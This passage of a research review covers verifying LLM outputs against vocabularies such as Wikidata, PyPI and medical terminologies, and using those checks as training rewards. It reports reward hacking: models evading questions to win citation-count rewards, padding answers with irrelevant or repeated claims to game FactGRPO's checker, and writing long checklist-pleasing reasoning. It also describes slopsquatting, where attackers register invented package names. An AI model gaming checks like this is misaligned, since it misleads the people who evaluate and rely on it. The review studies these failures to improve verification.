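Verifying citations before rewarding them also doesn't, by itself, stop a model from avoiding the question. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a reward based on surface features such as the number of citations. A model could get as high a reward by never committing to an answer as by giving the right one. The paper recommends adding a reward for correct answers or a penalty for giving none.

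Some researchers want to reward models for getting a statute's meaning right, instead of its number. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models to translate statutes into computer code, which a formal verifier would check. Tests would come from legal commentary and worked examples. Where lawyers disagree about a statute, this reward would favour the commentators' interpretation.

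## Extending the checks beyond specialist fields

Doctors, drug regulators and courts already maintained, for other purposes, most of the vocabularies described so far. Tanna and Jindal suggest that their overlap reward would work "wherever such a vocabulary exists". They name law, MeSH (the National Library of Medicine's headings for indexing research papers) and ChEBI as possible next uses, but say they have tested none of these. MeSH would be a fairly easy test because the UMLS already includes its terms. Other researchers have tried lookups further from medicine, for software packages and general knowledge.

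### What a field needs

Suppose a chatbot advises someone to thaw a frozen chicken on the kitchen counter overnight. This is unsafe because bacteria multiply at room temperature. But a lookup would find no error even if "chicken" and "kitchen counter" had identifiers, because both identifiers would be correct.

The results in medicine and law suggest that a field needs to meet five conditions:

1. Each thing has a stable identifier.
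2. The list covers nearly everything that a correct answer might mention.
3. Software can link the model's wording to the right identifier.
4. The errors that matter usually produce a wrong identifier.
5. Someone pays for upkeep, or volunteers do the work.

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Field | Identifiers | Coverage | Linking | Do errors change an identifier? | Upkeep |
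|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | Good | Good | Good for drugs, weaker for symptoms | A wrong drug does, a wrong dose doesn't | Paid staff |
| Chemistry | Good | Good for known compounds | Fairly good | A wrong compound does, a wrong temperature doesn't | Paid staff |
| Software packages | Good, but anyone can add one | Nearly complete | Good, with some confusing names | An invented package does, a bug in the code doesn't | Registries, with no review of new packages |
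| History | Good | Patchy | Hard when names are shared | A wrong person does, a wrong explanation doesn't | Volunteers |
| Everyday advice | Few | Poor | Poor | Rarely | None |

Chemistry is probably the easiest next step, since linkers already match chemical names to the right entries fairly well. Everyday advice meets almost none of the conditions, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't help much because the errors are mostly in the recommended actions.

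### Invented software packages

Programmers usually use some code written by others, which they download as packages. A Python programmer can type "pip install" and a package's name to download it from PyPI, Python's public registry. JavaScript has a similar registry called npm. If a model suggests a package that isn't in the registry, looking up the name will reveal the error.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About 20% of the suggested packages did not exist, and the models produced 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

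Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%. The lowest rate matched that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study.

Even this simple check raised false alarms. Churilov first used a saved list of packages from 2025, then repeated the check against the live registries in November 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 removed mentions were:

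- 189 import names of real packages
- 51 packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list
- 44 strings that no registry would accept as a name
- 12 others, mostly names whose status was unclear

Import names cause false alarms because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. For example, programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2". These false alarms resemble those caused by unlisted synonyms in medicine, and the 51 missing packages are a case of version drift. Together, the two problems account for 17% of the original flags.

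Python also has built-in modules that nobody needs to install. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that leaving these out of the reference list raised the measured rate of invented packages from 24.7% to 32.3%, so almost a quarter of the flags from the incomplete list were false alarms. Retrieving relevant information for the models before they answered lowered the corrected rate to 11.5%, much as searching a terminology server reduced invented medical codes.

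### When an attacker registers the name

An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and register malicious software under one of those names. A developer who follows a model's suggestion may then install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a word that the blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation between its author and Seth Larson in April 2025.

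An existence check accepts a package name once an attacker has registered it. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. MedDRA is much harder to manipulate because medical officers review every proposed term. A vocabulary used as a check therefore also needs control over who can add entries.

So far, such registrations seem rare. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were registered as packages within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Most of the others have not been examined, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

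All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring package names as a model writes them. But if a system like this relies on the registry, it will accept a name that an attacker has registered.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second check for packages that exist. A small trained classifier examines each package's name and registry entry, relying mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page. The two checks flagged 179 names in 385 runs. About half were already on PyPI, so Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would have missed half of the bad suggestions.

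This probably overstates the problem. Of the 90 flags for existing names, 54 were for "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", which are also the import names of well-known packages. For example, "import PIL" is correct if the programmer has installed Pillow. Raj and Sahu's software collects names from both import lines and installation commands, so many of these flags may be false alarms. The command "pip install pil" would be a real error, because it could fetch someone else's package.

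### Training on a package registry

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use PyPI to train a model as well as to check it:

1. The model answers a programming question and lists the packages it would use.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
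4. When a question no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of training, the model rewords it and the process continues.

For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. For a larger DeepSeek model, the share of invented packages fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the programming score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

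The researchers trained on only 20 questions and tested on 40 reworded versions of them. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks.

Attackers could also corrupt the training. If someone registers an invented name before the researchers save their copy of the list, training will make the model more likely to suggest that package. Churilov's results suggest this would affect few names, although an attacker would presumably choose the ones models invent most often.

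The method works partly because a package name has a distinct place in the code, so training can target the name alone. Spracklen and colleagues exclude errors spread across a whole clause. The advice about thawing chicken is such an error, since no single name in it is wrong.

### Checking general claims against Wikidata

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit. It gives people, places, books and many other things their own identifiers. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) counted 1.7 billion statements in Wikidata, and 72% of them had at least one reference.

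*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a typical check. A language model writes facts about subjects such as Jane Austen and the Second World War in a form that software can read. The software searches Wikidata for the people, works and places in each fact, then checks whether Wikidata records the stated relation. This suits relations such as "born in" and "written by", but a claim about why a war began would be much harder to check.

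The larger problem is that Wikidata lacks many real entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things named in those facts, and so on. This produced a graph of 1.6 million entities and 38.4 million triples. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, but web sources confirmed that 90.5% of the missing ones were real.

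If a check flagged every entity missing from Wikidata, it would treat 1,000 such entities as follows:

| Result | Entities |
|---|---|
| Found in Wikidata | 632 |
| Flagged, but confirmed by web sources | 333 |
| Flagged, plausible but unconfirmed | 18 |
| Flagged, with no evidence that they exist | 17 |

Only about 5% of the flags would be for entities that might be invented. An ordinary conversation should produce fewer false alarms, because this way of questioning a model brings up many obscure subjects. Most of the entities missing from Wikidata appeared only once in GPT-5.1's graph.

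*LLMpedia* shows the same pattern for whole claims. Its researchers checked 20,092 claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. As the subjects moved further from the starting point, the share confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. The researchers conclude that the model did not make more false claims about remote subjects, but their evidence can't establish this because some of the claims they couldn't verify may have been false.

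The choice of reference can change which training method appears to work. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares checking claims in model-written biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article with checking them against a web search. The Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search supported. Two training methods, FactGRPO and FLAME, seemed to make a model less accurate under the web search check but more accurate under the Wikipedia check.

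Wikidata's coverage is also uneven. In the part of Wikidata that Shen and colleagues could match to Wikipedia text, 58% of the facts concerned people, places and organisations, and 52% of the subjects with map coordinates were in Europe or North America. A check based on Wikidata will probably raise more false alarms about other topics and regions.

Shared names make linking difficult. Hu and colleagues' graph contains 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and "Munich" can mean a city or a film. Software has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which one is meant.

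Some systems ignore the coverage problem. *ClaimPKG* (2025) gives a language model triples from a graph and instructs it to treat them as all the relevant knowledge available. This is the same closed-world assumption that caused false alarms with medical graphs.

Missing facts matter less when researchers are building a dataset. For *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), a model proposed triples and software kept only the 432,562 it could verify in Wikidata. Discarding a true triple did little harm because the dataset had to be reliable but didn't have to be complete. A check on a chatbot's answer would raise a false alarm for each true triple it couldn't verify.

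### Building a graph from text

If a field has no suitable vocabulary, software can build a graph from documents. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, did this for agriculture, law and medicine, with 20 to 38 megabytes of text for each. Their method, K2V, works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, extracts entities and relations from the text, and software joins them into a graph.
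2. Software picks a chain of three entities and hides one.
3. The large model turns the chain into a fill-in-the-blank question whose answer is the hidden name.
4. It also writes a checklist of what good reasoning about the question should include.
5. A smaller model practises on the questions. A fixed rule checks its answers, and another language model compares its reasoning with the checklist.

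A right answer earns 6 points, plus up to 1 point for the share of the checklist that the reasoning satisfies. A wrong answer earns neither. Correct formatting earns up to 0.75 points in either case. Withholding reasoning points from wrong answers avoids a weakness of Kansal and Jha's path reward, under which a wrong answer could outscore a right one. When the researchers gave points for reasoning even if the answer was wrong, a 3B model's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 78% to 72%. The model had learned to write long answers that satisfied the checklist.

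The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column is for the best of four other ways of creating training questions from the same text.

| Field | Standard chat version | Best alternative | K2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 69.1% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Law | 66.3% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Medicine | 79.0% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

K2V was about 3 points better than the best alternative in each field. This is encouraging evidence that graph-based training can work outside medicine. However, this result doesn't test Tanna and Jindal's proposal, because K2V compares names from an automatically built graph instead of identifiers from a maintained vocabulary.

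The graph itself contains errors. Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations with the source text and found that 97% and 95.5% were consistent with it. Each question depends on three entities and two relations. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are consistent with the text is

0.97³ × 0.955² ≈ 0.83

About one question in six could therefore depend on at least one error. Qwen2.5-72B gave a much lower estimate of accuracy, rating only 73% of the extracted entities correct, but it was evaluating its own output and may have used a different standard.

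The students compared the graph only with the source text, which may itself be wrong, so their results don't ensure that the graph is factually accurate, although the researchers say they do. The medical text came from online encyclopedias and textbooks, and the legal text from an existing set of questions and answers. If one of these sources contains a mistake, K2V can turn the mistake into the expected answer, and a model that answers correctly will lose the reward.

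### The cost of building and upkeep

Automatic construction is cheap. Creating K2V's graphs, questions and checklists took 282 hours (about 12 days) on one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. Hu and colleagues spent $6,992 over 70 days on their graph of GPT-5.1's knowledge, or about one dollar per 5,500 triples. They estimate that the effort behind Wikidata was worth several million dollars, although Wikidata is far larger.

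However, the cheaper graph is a poor external check. Human reviewers judged 2% of a sample of 200 triples false, and a language model with web search judged 0.5% of a larger sample false. At these rates, the whole graph would contain between about 190,000 and 770,000 false triples. None of the triples has a reference that a reviewer could consult. If a developer used the graph to check GPT-5.1, the same mistake could easily appear in both the answer and the graph.

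The quality of such a graph also depends heavily on the model. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), an earlier graph built from GPT-4.1, had a far higher rate of false triples, at 19.5%.

Expert curation costs more because people have to examine individual entries, but automatically built graphs also need upkeep. Hu and colleagues' graph preserves what GPT-5.1 had learned by the end of its training. Updating it means either repeating the process with a newer model or adding software that finds and replaces outdated facts.

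A developer can reduce the work of curation by having experts review only the entries that a check uses most. Raj and Sahu's hand-written list of import names had 24 entries, and only four of them came up in 300 programming requests. A short list like this can prevent many false alarms if someone keeps it current.

Licences can also affect the choice of source. Anyone can reuse Wikidata's statements without conditions. Wikipedia's text requires attribution, and anyone who adapts it must share the result under the same terms. A developer who stores passages from Wikipedia as evidence for each triple therefore has more obligations than one who stores only the triples.

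### Searching for evidence or asking another model

Search-based fact-checking doesn't need a vocabulary. Software retrieves passages about a claim, and a language model decides whether they support it. This allows it to check explanations and advice as well as names, but it is still unreliable. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports the following accuracy on 714 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, and its harder successor:

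| Method | FEVER (216 claims) | FEVER 2.0 (498 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 63.4% | 52.4% |
| Agent with search tools | 65.3% | 49.4% |

The agent corrected 75 of the single-pass method's wrong verdicts but got 86 claims wrong that the single-pass method had judged correctly. Across all the claims, the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

A model can learn to game search-based checks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that a model trained with FactGRPO raised its score by adding repeated claims, irrelevant claims and statements that weren't factual claims, all of which the checker counted as supported. Concept overlap is less vulnerable to this padding because it penalizes unrelated concepts.

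A developer can instead ask a second model to judge the answer without any search. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review evidence that small changes, such as reordering the options, can alter a judge model's verdicts. The effect can be as large as the improvement being measured. The paper recommends a fixed check wherever one exists.

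When developers use fixed checks as training rewards, models can become less likely to leave questions unanswered. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had further reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both models attempted, but only modestly accurate on the additional questions it answered. Supervised training on reasoning caused a similar drop in unanswered questions for other models, so fixed rewards aren't the only cause. This is a particular problem in fields with patchy vocabularies, where a model should sometimes admit that it doesn't know.

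A developer can combine these methods according to the kind of claim. For an answer about a peace treaty, software could look up the signatories and date in Wikidata, then search historians' work for evidence about why the war ended. For the advice about thawing chicken, it could retrieve official food-safety guidance.
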